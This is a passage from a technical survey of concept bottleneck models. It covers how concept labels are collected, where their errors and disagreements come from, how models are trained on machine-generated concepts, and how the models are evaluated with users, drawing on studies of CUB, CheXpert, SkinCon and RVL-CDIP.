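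With this method, annotators rarely get questions about attributes that are unusual for a kind of object. A network needs examples of those rare combinations to learn to separate concepts that usually occur together. Attributes that nobody asked about should count as unknown in training, not as absent. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) has a separate value for unknown attributes, although its labels come from a model.

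In active learning, the model being trained helps to choose which label to collect next. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) compares choosing concept values at random, by how uncertain the model is about them, and by both that uncertainty and how much they affect the output. If a model gives consolidation a probability of 0.5 and effusion 0.98, a radiologist's time is better spent labeling consolidation, unless the model's final layer hardly uses it.

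Choosing what to label by model uncertainty depends on reliable uncertainty estimates. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that the estimates of some models are often uninformative, and this method will not select a concept that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Patterson and Hays avoided using an image classifier to choose their questions because it might miss the most unusual-looking examples. In Debole and colleagues' experiments, choosing uncertain concepts worked better than choosing at random, but the random version still beat the competing methods, so most of the advantage came from spreading the labels. Labels chosen by uncertainty also over-represent cases that were hard for one particular model, which makes them a poor sample for estimating how common a concept is or how accurate another model will be.

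## Errors, disagreement and bias in the labels

A project needs to check how far it can rely on its labels, because four faults are common and they need different remedies. Two of them can arise when several people mark which birds in a set of photographs have a red throat. An annotator sometimes clicks the wrong box, which is a random error that a second opinion will usually expose. The error is systematic if all the annotators tick "red throat" whenever they recognise a species known for one, even if the bird in the picture is a female with a brown throat. More annotators with the same habit would repeat the error, so the project has to change its instructions or find people with different knowledge.

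Two careful annotators may also disagree about an orange-red throat because "red" has no sharp boundary. Neither has made a mistake, and the project can define the colour more narrowly or record both answers. Finally, someone may leave the box empty because the throat is in shadow, and the software may wrongly store the blank as "absent" instead of "unknown".

Skirzyński and colleagues looked for faults in the ten datasets that researchers use most for concept bottleneck models. They found noisy labels in six (and could not check a seventh), missing values in five and subjective concepts in eight. Every dataset had at least one of these problems.

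Reviewers can separate errors from ambiguous cases only if the question they answer allows it. *CleanPatrick* (2025) describes a review of skin photographs in which annotators saw the recorded diagnosis and said whether it was "clearly wrong". A diagnosis that was unlikely but possible did not count as an error. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, used finer categories to audit 400,000 scanned documents, each labelled with one of 16 types such as letter or invoice. They found that another type was correct in 3.8% of cases, while a further 5.2% fitted none of the types, 1.5% fitted more than one, and 1.0% remained undecided. The labels in both studies are the answers a network learns to predict, not concept labels, but the same distinctions apply to concept labels.

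Some of these errors depend on how the auditor defines the labels. The dataset came without definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. Scanned cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and the pair assigned cheques to "budget" because they were more common there. A cheque labelled "invoice" then counted as an error.

### Agreement beyond chance

Projects often estimate label error from how often independent annotators agree, but this can mislead when a concept is rare. Suppose two annotators look at the same 1,000 images, each marks a concept in 100 of them, and they give the same answer for 900. Only 50 images were marked by both, so when one annotator marks an image, the other has marked it only half the time.

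Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share to expect if the annotators marked images independently at their own rates. In the example, *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If each had marked half of the images, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. (Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, such as the radiologists who read the chest X-rays.)

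If matching unticked boxes count as agreement, chance alone would produce about 86% agreement on the SkinCon concepts, so the dermatologists' 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56.

Kappa also depends on how common the concept is. If two annotators make independent errors and are each right 95% of the time, whether the concept is present or absent, their kappa is 0.81 for a concept in half of the images and 0.45 for one in 5% of them. A low kappa for a rare concept therefore does not prove that it is harder to recognise.

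A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, because annotators who share a misconception will agree with each other. Larson and Leach report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 on 1,500 documents, but their annotators worked from the same written criteria, so the figure measures how consistently they applied those criteria.

### What a majority vote can repair

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

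$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

With five annotators the figure is 94.2%, and it keeps rising as more join.

Now suppose that all annotators make the same mistake on a tenth of the images, perhaps because the guidelines are misleading there. On the rest, each annotator is right eight times out of nine, and so is still right on 80% of all images. The majority of three is now right on 86.9% of the images, and adding more annotators cannot raise this above 90%.

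Voting can even increase errors. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of recognising redness on dark skin, a majority of three will recognise it 35% of the time. A larger panel would miss it more often, and its nearly unanimous result would look reliable.

### Random errors in concept labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much random label errors harm a concept bottleneck model. Using the bird photographs of CUB and the animal photographs of AwA2, they flipped each concept label in training (from present to absent, or the reverse) with a fixed probability. They also changed species labels at random. Errors in the concept labels alone did almost as much harm as errors in both kinds of label together. In the table, the alignment score measures how closely the model's internal values match the true concepts.

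| Dataset | Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Alignment | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 0% | 96.5% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| CUB (birds) | 20% | 91.6% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| CUB (birds) | 40% | 85.4% | 58.4% | 4.0% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 0% | 78.5% | 76.4% | 86.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 20% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 82.3% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 40% | 75.3% | 68.5% | 41.9% |

Flipping just 10% of the bird labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. Concept accuracy fell less, but at 40% noise the model got about 16 of the 112 concepts wrong in each photograph, up from 4. The errors were concentrated in the roughly 23% of concepts that lost more accuracy than average. At 40% noise, the model predicted these correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 99% for the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the model's answer were all among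 that 23%.

Random flipping makes "present" labels especially unreliable for rare concepts. If 5% of the photographs show a concept and 40% of the labels flip, 41% of the photographs are labelled "present", but only 7% of those show the concept. Human annotators are unlikely to make this kind of error, because someone who overlooks a rare feature does not usually also see it in hundreds of pictures that lack it. The results at 40% therefore poorly predict what happens with real datasets.

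Correcting concepts by hand did not fully restore accuracy, because the final layer had learned the wrong weights. When Park and colleagues supplied the true value of every concept, the model trained on unaltered labels reached 99.8% accuracy. The model trained with 20% noise reached 95.7%, and the one trained with 40% noise reached 53.1%, which is lower than the model trained on unaltered labels achieved without corrections. Models trained on noisy labels were also more sensitive to errors in the corrections.

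When only a few concepts can be corrected, it helps to start with those for which the model's predictions are least certain. At 20% noise, five random corrections raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised it to 71.2%. Park and colleagues combined this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes in its weights don't raise the loss much. After ten corrections, accuracy was 85.1% at 20% noise but only 12.4% at 40%.

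It also matters which concepts a corrector gets wrong, and average accuracy doesn't show this. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model on their cartoon robots. Each got about 80% of the concepts right, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's 11%. The language model was no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

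### Training on doubtful labels

The ordinary loss treats every label as correct. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss based on the weaker assumption that the recorded label is better than the model's own guess. During training, the model samples a value for each concept from its predicted probabilities, and is pushed towards the label only if the sampled value differs from it.

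Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. On average, the ordinary loss pushes the model toward that label with a strength of 1 − *p*, and the new loss with a strength of (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.9 the push falls from 0.10 to 0.01, but at *p* = 0.1 only from 0.90 to 0.81. A wrong label therefore keeps most of its influence when the model gives it a low probability. Penaloza and colleagues prove that label errors distort the updates less under their loss, but halving the ordinary loss would satisfy the same inequality, so their experiments are better evidence than the proof.

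With no added noise, the new loss raised species accuracy on the birds from 75.3% to 80.0%. In a more realistic test, Penaloza and colleagues flipped more of the labels that workers had been less sure about, from 10% of the most certain to 40% of the least certain. Accuracy was then 73.3% with the ordinary loss and 79.3% with the new one, and the AUC for concepts was 0.88 with the ordinary loss and 0.91 with the new one.

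With the ordinary loss, this noise lowered species accuracy by only two points, far less than the 10% noise in Park and colleagues' experiment did. The two experiments used different networks and training, but leakage may explain part of the difference. Penaloza and colleagues trained concepts and answer jointly, and a model that leaks can stay accurate even when its concept values get worse. The AUC for concepts did fall, from 0.94 to 0.88, which a developer who checked only species accuracy would not have seen.

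When someone can identify the wrong labels, correcting them is better than an intervention, which changes one prediction and leaves the faulty concept predictor unchanged. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a way to update the model by estimating what its weights would have been if it had been trained on the corrected labels. This avoids retraining, but the result is an approximation.

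### Systematic errors that models learn

The bird labels contain errors even before anyone adds noise. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the usual species-level labels with the original labels for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement rose to just 84% when they included only labels that workers had marked as definite, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. Many of the concepts are not visible in the photograph.

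This affected which part of the bird a model used as evidence. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image, so every score can be traced to its source. After training on species-level labels, the patch was close to the right body part for 80% of the head concepts but only 18% of the body concepts. The head identifies the species well, and the model had learned to use it as evidence for wings and tails too. Training on the labels for individual photographs changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, though the model was still below 10% for tails and legs. The photograph labels were better for learning where a concept is than the consistent species labels, despite containing plenty of random error.

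Automatic checks often miss systematic errors. A common method trains a model on the labels and flags those to which it assigns a low probability. Larson and Leach found that this did not work on their documents, because the errors followed regular patterns, which the models learned. In the audit, 31% of the documents labelled "letter" had a faulty label, and most of those given a new label were memos. The collection also contains copies of a placeholder page for unavailable images, usually labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers they trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including 11 that had other labels.

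The best published accuracy on this dataset is 98.8%, yet about 10.5% of its labels are faulty. If the test set has a similar error rate to the rest, the most accurate model must have reproduced most of the errors. Larson and Leach could establish the error rate only by having seven student volunteers look at every document, which took about two years. An earlier review of a sample found a slightly lower rate, perhaps partly because some patterns are visible only to someone who has seen a whole category.

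### Blanks that count as "absent"

In CheXpert, the large X-ray collection, software extracted the training labels from radiologists' written reports. Furby and colleagues used a version that labels every finding not mentioned in the report as "absent" and every uncertain one as "present". But a radiologist may leave out a finding because it is old, minor or irrelevant to the referring doctor's question.

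Suppose that reports mention a finding in only 40% of the patients who have it, and that the omissions are unrelated to how the X-ray looks. A model trained on labels from these reports would minimise cross-entropy by outputting 0.4 for an X-ray that plainly shows the finding. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it would display "absent" for every patient. Its AUC could still be excellent, because patients with the finding would score higher than those without it.

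Leaving unknown values out of the loss avoids this. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which hiding 90% of the available concept labels left task accuracy on one dataset essentially unchanged and lowered concept accuracy by 1.8 points. Wrong labels did more harm overall than missing ones. The most extreme comparison is unfair, because flipping 90% of yes-or-no labels almost reverses their meaning, but there is a good reason to expect the general result. For a concept present in half of the examples, a label that is wrong with probability *q* retains a fraction

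$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

of its information. At *q* = 0.3 this is 0.12, so flipping 30% of the labels loses as much information as hiding 88% of them. An annotator who is unsure should therefore be free to leave a label blank, provided that the dataset records the blank as unknown.

Leaving blanks out of the loss is not enough for positive-only labels, which record what is present and leave everything else unmarked. Every remaining label is "present", so a model could minimize the loss by always predicting "present". The project also needs some confirmed absences or an estimate of how often annotators omit a concept. If radiologists mention a finding in 40% of the cases where it is present, the project can divide the predicted probability of a mention by 0.4 to estimate the probability that the finding is present. This works only if the omissions are unrelated to the image, but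 radiologists are probably more likely to omit a faint opacity than an obvious one.

### Annotators' habits

Annotators develop routines, and a model can learn them instead of the task. For example, the e-SNLI explanations followed set patterns that gave away the label. Larson and Leach cite Gururangan and colleagues (2018) as evidence of such shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

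Assembling a collection can also introduce artefacts. The scanned documents came from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and 92% of them bear identification codes. A classifier that received only features of these codes classified 69% of the documents correctly among 16 types. When Larson and Leach removed the codes, one leading model lost 11 points of accuracy.

The same can happen with concept labels if each annotator works on a different part of the data. Suppose one worker labels all the photographs of a species and says "rufous" where everyone else says "red". The concept "rufous" then identifies the species, even though other species are the same colour. Assigning photographs to workers at random prevents this. Developers can also train a model on some annotators' labels and test it on the labels of others. If accuracy is lower on the others' labels than on new photographs labelled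 by the original annotators, the model has partly learned the original annotators' habits.

### Who is in the pictures, who labels and who chooses the concepts

An overall error rate can hide a gap such as SkinCon's, where the labels record redness less often on dark skin. If four fifths of redness cases are on light skin, and annotators recognise 90% of those but only 50% of the cases on dark skin, they still recognise 82% overall. A network trained on these labels would learn to miss redness on dark skin, and its misses would count as correct on a test set labelled by the same annotators. Projects should compare error rates between groups of patients, using reference labels from dermatologists experienced with dark skin.

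The concepts are chosen before labelling begins, so checking the labels can't reveal the effects of that choice. The attributes in COCO Attributes came from words in *New York Times* articles, and two dermatologists chose SkinCon's terms using a textbook. A different newspaper or different doctors might have produced a different list. Frequency cutoffs also exclude concepts. The knee X-ray models left out features present in 5% or fewer of the training images, so they would have no concept for a sign that matters to 4% of patients, and a radiologist couldn't correct it later.

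Some concepts or answers are matters of taste. Skirzyński and colleagues mention that researchers often train these models to predict attractiveness from facial features. Attractiveness labels record the annotators' preferences, and a majority vote would make those preferences look like a property of the face.

Designers can also build their assumptions into the final layer. Skirzyński and colleagues used a robot task in which having knees was evidence against one of the two types. They imagined a practitioner who saw knees on both types and so ruled out a negative weight for that concept. Before any corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the original because it no longer relied on a concept it could not detect. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

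### Keeping disagreement

Majority voting is appropriate when the question has a definite answer and the errors are random. For a vague concept, it discards information. An X-ray in which three of five radiologists see consolidation gets the same label as one in which all five do, although the first is probably much harder to read. Voting can also discard a correct minority answer, as it will every time if only one of five dermatologists can recognise redness on dark skin.

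Having annotators label some items twice helps to distinguish disagreement from error. If annotators often contradict their own earlier answers, the errors are probably random. If each annotator gives the same answer both times but they still differ from one another, they are using the label differently or know different things. Discussion may settle these disagreements, and those that remain are the best candidates for keeping in the dataset.

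The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on shares. With three votes out of five, the target is 0.6 and the loss for that concept is

$$-0.6\,\log p - 0.4\,\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. Training on the five labels as separate examples has the same effect. When there is only one annotator per example, the annotator's stated certainty can serve as a partial substitute. Saralajew and colleagues gave a definite label a weight of 1 in the loss and a label for something not visible a weight of 0.1.

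Researchers face the same choice when they combine highlights from several annotators. Kamp and colleagues made two versions of the highlights in HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. One version kept every word that any annotator had marked, to allow for human variation, and the other kept only the words that all of them had marked. If three annotators each mark one shared word and one word that nobody else marked, the first version contains four words and the second contains one. Neither version records that all three annotators marked one of the words and only one annotator marked each of the others.

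A concept bottleneck model makes disagreement harder to use, because it shows only one value per concept. A value of 0.6 for consolidation could mean that 60% of radiologists would see it. It could also mean that the X-ray is blurred and the model is unsure, even though radiologists would all agree if they had a sharper image. The user should respond differently in the two cases, asking for another X-ray in the second.

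Corrections also become ambiguous if the final layer has learned from shares. Suppose a radiologist sees consolidation on the film and sets the value to 1. The layer will treat this as unanimous agreement, so with the weight of 3.0 from the earlier pneumonia example, her correction adds 1.2 to the score. Counting her as a sixth reader instead would raise the share from 0.60 to 0.67 and the score by only 0.2. The right adjustment depends on whether she knows something that the other five readers did not.

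A model could display the expected share of readers and its own uncertainty as two numbers, but the user would have to decide which to correct. Splitting "consolidation" into narrower concepts would reduce the disagreement but require more labels. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would make corrections simple but discard the disagreement that the project paid several readers to record.

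## Concept labels produced by other models

When it is too expensive to have people label every concept, other models can produce the labels from only the images and their class labels. A language model lists the concepts, an image-text model scores every image for each concept, and the scores replace the human labels. Researchers can then build a concept bottleneck model for a dataset without concept labels, but no person has looked at the images to decide whether each concept is present.

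### From class names to concept scores

Label-free CBM and LaBo (short for "language in a bottle"), both from 2023, were early examples. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) describes how Label-free CBM makes its list of concepts. For each class, the method prompts GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising it, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. It then discards phrases that are too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or absent from the training images. This left 370 concepts for the bird photographs of CUB and 4,741 for ImageNet. Because the prompts cover surroundings, "water" could become a concept for a duck.

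Both methods get their scores from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *E<sub>V</sub>*(*x*) and a phrase *t<sub>j</sub>* into another list *E<sub>T</sub>*(*t<sub>j</sub>*). The score for concept *j* measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$c_j(x) = \frac{E_V(x)\cdot E_T(t_j)}{\|E_V(x)\|\,\|E_T(t_j)\|}$$

LaBo passes these scores directly to its final layer, so CLIP has to process every new image. Label-free CBM instead trains a new layer on top of an ordinary network to reproduce the scores. For each concept, it centres CLIP's scores and the layer's outputs on zero across the training images, cubes them and compares the two sets of values. Cubing turns a value of 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so strong matches count most. Because centring removes the absolute level of the scores, the layer learns which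 images match a phrase better than others do, but not what score indicates that the property is present.

In both methods, a linear layer then learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

### What a similarity score measures

A high score means that CLIP associates the image with the phrase, but it is not evidence that the property is visible. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) reports that Label-free CBM's list for the bird photographs included "a loud, harsh cry" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", and that LaBo's included "song is a trill".

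Suppose CLIP scores "a loud caw" at 0.27 for photographs of crows and 0.21 for photographs of canaries. The final layer can use this concept to separate the species perfectly, and the model's explanation will be that the bird is a crow because of its loud caw. A visible property such as "black wings" may also score highly because the phrase is associated with crows, even when a branch hides the wings.

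A model can therefore answer accurately even when its concepts are wrong, and if the list is long enough, the choice of concepts has little effect on accuracy. If a network describes an image with *n* numbers *a*, and the concept layer computes *K* scores *c* = *Ma*, the final layer can usually recover *a* from *c* once *K* is at least *n*. It can then compute anything an ordinary final layer could, whatever phrases are attached to the scores. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, earlier studies found that random words could match the accuracy of real concepts once *K* was about half of *n*, provided the final layer could use all the scores freely.

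### Requiring the concept to be found in the picture

One response is to tie each score to a place in the image. Benou and Riklin Raviv draw a red circle around each point of a grid in turn and have CLIP score the marked image. The resulting map for each concept still consists of similarity scores, but a user can raise or lower the concept in one region and see how the model's answer changes.

VLG-CBM (2024) uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, which takes a phrase and returns boxes around matching parts of the image, each with a confidence score. A concept counts as present only if the detector finds it with enough confidence. These yes-or-no labels allow the concept layer to be trained with the same cross-entropy loss as on human labels. Training can also include cut-outs of the boxes, so that its concept predictions depend less on the background.

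A bounding box is better evidence that a concept is present than a similarity score for the whole image, but a detector can draw a box around the wrong thing. VLG-CBM's filtered concept list for the bird images still included "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse".

The original version of VLG-CBM also looked for each concept only in images of the classes it had been assigned to. If the detector draws a box for "a loud caw" in most crow photographs and never searches canary photographs for it, the concept becomes a second label for "crow". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tested this by replacing the concepts with random words. It measured how many concepts a prediction depends on by counting the fewest whose contributions add up to 95% of the total size of all contributions to the score. With random words, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of an ordinary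 network on the bird images using an average of only 1.5 concepts.

When the detector searched every image for every concept, accuracy dropped for both random words and real concepts, and real concepts did slightly better than random words when few concepts contributed. This seems a fairer test of the labels, but on ImageNet it would take a graphics processor about 300 days.

### Machine labels against human labels

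Debole and colleagues measured how well such labels agree with human ones. They gave every labelling model the same human-made list of concepts, so bad phrases from a language model could not affect the result. In the table, precision is the share of the model's "present" labels that match the human label, and recall is the share of concepts humans labelled present that the model also labelled present. LLaVA-Phi3, a small image-and-text model, answered a yes-or-no question about each concept.

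| Labelling model | Simple objects: precision, recall | Faces: precision, recall | Birds: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The results were worst on the simple objects. Each image shows five of the 42 concepts, so marking concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.12, and LLaVA-Phi3 did hardly better. Software generated these images, so their reference labels are exact and the disagreements are model errors. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such images in training. The reference labels for the faces include "attractive" and "big lips", so some of the disagreement there is subjective.

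The high figures for the birds may be misleading. Each question to LLaVA-Phi3 began with the class of the image, and the reference labels are identical for all photographs of a species. A model could therefore match many of the labels from learned information about the species, without using the photograph. On the faces, the class was the person's gender, from which a model could predict "wearing lipstick" or "no beard". This may partly explain why the bottleneck model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's face labels had nearly the maximum score for leakage. When LLaVA-Phi3 gave no usable answer, the researchers recorded the concept as absent, which repeats the problem of blanks in human labels.

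In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues compared whole bottleneck models trained on human labels with ones trained on machine labels. The table gives F1 scores for the answers and for the concepts.

| Source of concept labels | Faces: answers, concepts | Birds: answers, concepts | Skin lesions: answers, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96, 0.77 | 0.69, 0.86 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| LaBo | 0.98, 0.55 | 0.27, 0.56 | 0.57, 0.42 |
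| Label-free CBM | 0.99, 0.58 | 0.67, 0.48 | 0.51, 0.42 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98, 0.54 | 0.60, 0.79 | 0.43, 0.42 |

On the faces, all three machine-labelled models predicted gender better than the model trained on human labels, although their concepts were much less accurate. On the birds, Label-free CBM gave better answers than VLG-CBM but had far worse concepts, so comparing only the answers would lead a developer to choose the wrong model for users who need to read or correct the concepts. On the skin lesions, where the concepts are seven diagnoses, the machine-labelled models had concept AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57, close to chance.

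These labelling models are small or several years old, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Debole and colleagues did not test larger models, which they expected might label better. More accurate labels may still not prevent leakage. In the journal version of the 2025 comparison, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) found that models with more accurate concepts also kept those concepts more distinct from one another, but leakage was not correlated with that distinctness.

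### Refining machine labels with a few human ones

The method in *Concepts Worth Having* spreads human labels from 340 images to similar ones and uses CLIP only to measure similarity. Its concepts were more accurate than those of all three machine-labelled models on every dataset. On the skin lesions, concept F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.67, which suggests that CLIP's measure of similarity was useful even where its concept scores were nearly worthless.

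The new method may not need the text half of CLIP. When Debole and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINOv3, an image model trained without human labels (and unrelated to Grounding DINO), the concept F1 for the birds rose from 0.82 to 0.89. The ordinary bottleneck trained on all the human labels scored 0.86, though it used a different image network. On the faces and skin lesions, a simple linear classifier trained on DINOv3's output and the same few labels did about as well as the new method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having some human labels and a good image model, and less from how the method spreads the labels.

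The method also gave more reliable probabilities, which help a user choose what to correct. Its calibration error for concepts was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the machine-labelled models.

### Naming features found inside a network

A list of concepts written by a language model may include some that the images don't show or that don't help with the task. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* instead takes its concepts from a network that has already learned the task. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the network's internal values as a combination of features, few of which are active for any one image. The researchers then give GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it, and ask it to name the feature. They told it not to use class names, and they merged names with nearly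 the same meaning.

The paper treats each name as a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, so it trains a new concept layer rather than using the features themselves as the bottleneck. GPT-4.1 provides the training labels for up to about 1,000 images per named concept. Half of these images are chosen because they activate the feature. Some of the others closely resemble the active images, which makes the distinction harder.

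Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. Each label costs about a seventieth of a cent. A crowd worker who takes three seconds per label at $15 an hour would cost about 90 times as much. Showing GPT-4.1 the images in grids of 25 saved money but made the labels slightly less accurate.

With an average of five contributing concepts, the model classified 73.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 69.1% for the version of VLG-CBM that searched every image. On skin lesions, its accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 79.4% for the original network.

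The evidence about the concepts themselves is weaker. Their AUC on the bird test images was 0.90, compared with 0.62 for VLG-CBM, but each model was scored on its own concepts against labels from its own labelling model. If GPT-4.1 consistently mistakes one feather pattern for another, a model that learns the mistake is scored as correct. The paper acknowledges that these scores show only that the labels are consistent and learnable. It also reports odd skin-tone concepts among the evidence for moles, and suggests that GPT-4.1 may have read too much into the highlighting.

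### Selecting a small set without concept labels

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses no concept labels. It also starts from the features of a sparse autoencoder, but uses a selection of them directly as the bottleneck. It adds features one at a time until a simple model can reproduce the outputs of an ordinary classifier, which serves as the teacher.

Each round looks at the images on which the simple model differs most from the teacher, and finds regions that the teacher relies on and the simple model neglects. Features active in those regions become candidates. Let *R* be the part of the teacher's output that the chosen features can't yet explain, and **c**<sub>*j*</sub> the strength of feature *j* in every image. The method adds the candidate with the highest score

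$$s_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{c}_j^{\top} R\|}{\|\mathbf{c}_j\|}$$

Suppose the unexplained part for four images is 3, 3, −3 and −3. A feature active only in the first two images scores 6/√2, or 4.2. A feature equally active in the first three scores 3/√3, or 1.7, because it would also change the third image's answer in the wrong direction.

During training, the final layer receives only the first few features on the list, and their number varies at random. After training, the model can therefore make a prediction once its confidence is high enough, without using the rest of the list. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of an ice bear.

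On six image datasets, the method used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. Choosing features at random took 231 concepts and left a gap of 2.1 points. The method reduced the number of concepts least on skin lesions, where the model needed 135 to reach even 90% of its own full accuracy, a list that a doctor would find hard to check.

The method chooses features that help to match the teacher, even if the teacher relies on bad evidence. Stammer and colleagues describe this limitation as "Faithfulness, Not Correctness". If the teacher recognises a disease by a hospital's marker, the bottleneck can include the marker as a concept. A person who reviews a few dozen concepts may spot it, but only if its name is right. An automated program assigns the names in the last step, and it can edit images to test what a feature responds to. Stammer and colleagues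 recommend that a person still check the names, and they leave the accuracy of the names as an open question.

### What people still have to label

People first have to define the concepts. A language model can suggest "consolidation", but radiologists have to decide whether it belongs on the list and which appearances count as examples of it. For features found inside a network, experts have to decide whether a proposed name matches a property they would recognise. A few labelled borderline examples, including some that do not count, can clarify a concept more than a longer definition.

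Experts also have to check the machine's labels, though a sample may be enough. Suppose a model marks a concept as present in 1,000 of 20,000 images. Experts examine 200 of the marked images and confirm 160, so about 800 of the 1,000 marks are right. They also examine 200 of the 19,000 unmarked images and find the concept in four. That 2% rate implies about 380 missed cases, so the model found roughly 68% of the images with the concept. Because the estimate rests on only four misses, the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 90%, and a rare concept may need a larger sample. The experts should not see the machine's labels while they work, and both samples should be random. Images chosen because they activate a feature, like those that GPT-4.1 labelled, would give a misleading error rate.

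The last task is correcting the labels. Experts can start with the least certain ones, but they also need to check some high-confidence ones to catch systematic errors. If the model keeps missing redness on dark skin, for example, dermatologists should label more photographs of dark skin and developers should retrain the concept layer.

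## Whether the trained models help the people who use them

When a model is trained and tested on the same kind of label, close agreement with the labels shows that the training worked, but not that the model is easier to understand. The agreement would be just as close if users misread the concepts or ignored them.

A better test gives people a task that should be easier if they understand the model, so a model can't pass just by reproducing its annotators' labels. Researchers can ask people to predict the model's output, which measures simulatability. They can also plant a fault, such as reliance on a hospital's marker, and count how many users notice it, or let users correct concepts and check whether the answers improve. The most direct test compares the decisions people make with and without the model's help.

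### What people can do with a list of concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied explanations that reproduce a trained classifier's output as a weighted sum of concepts. To find the weights, an analyst needs images with concept labels, usually from a different collection than the one used for training. They explained the same classifier of 365 kinds of scene twice, once with labelled images from ADE20k and once with labelled images from Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

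Other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of images. One method, which names individual units in the network after the concepts that activate them, gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal images. For example, it named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Concept activation vectors for the same concept, computed from the two collections, had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the collections' content differs. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the classifier's training data.

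They also questioned whether networks can detect the concepts in such explanations. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a pretrained network's internal values, and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the scene concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On the CUB bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. All five main concepts for "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were harder to detect than "bathroom", so a network probably does not recognise bathrooms by first detecting those concepts.

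This objection is weaker against bottleneck models, which learn the concepts directly. Koh and colleagues' models got only about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, although high accuracy is easier to reach when most concepts are absent.

In the user test, 125 Mechanical Turk workers tried to predict which of four scenes the classifier had chosen. Three groups ticked the concepts they saw in each image, and the screen updated a score for each scene. A fourth group saw example images instead.

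| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per image | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

In the concept groups, each person ticked concepts, and the scene that then had the highest score counted as their prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which correct ticks would give the classifier's answer, so every wrong prediction came from a mistake about the concepts. The example images worked almost as well and took less time.

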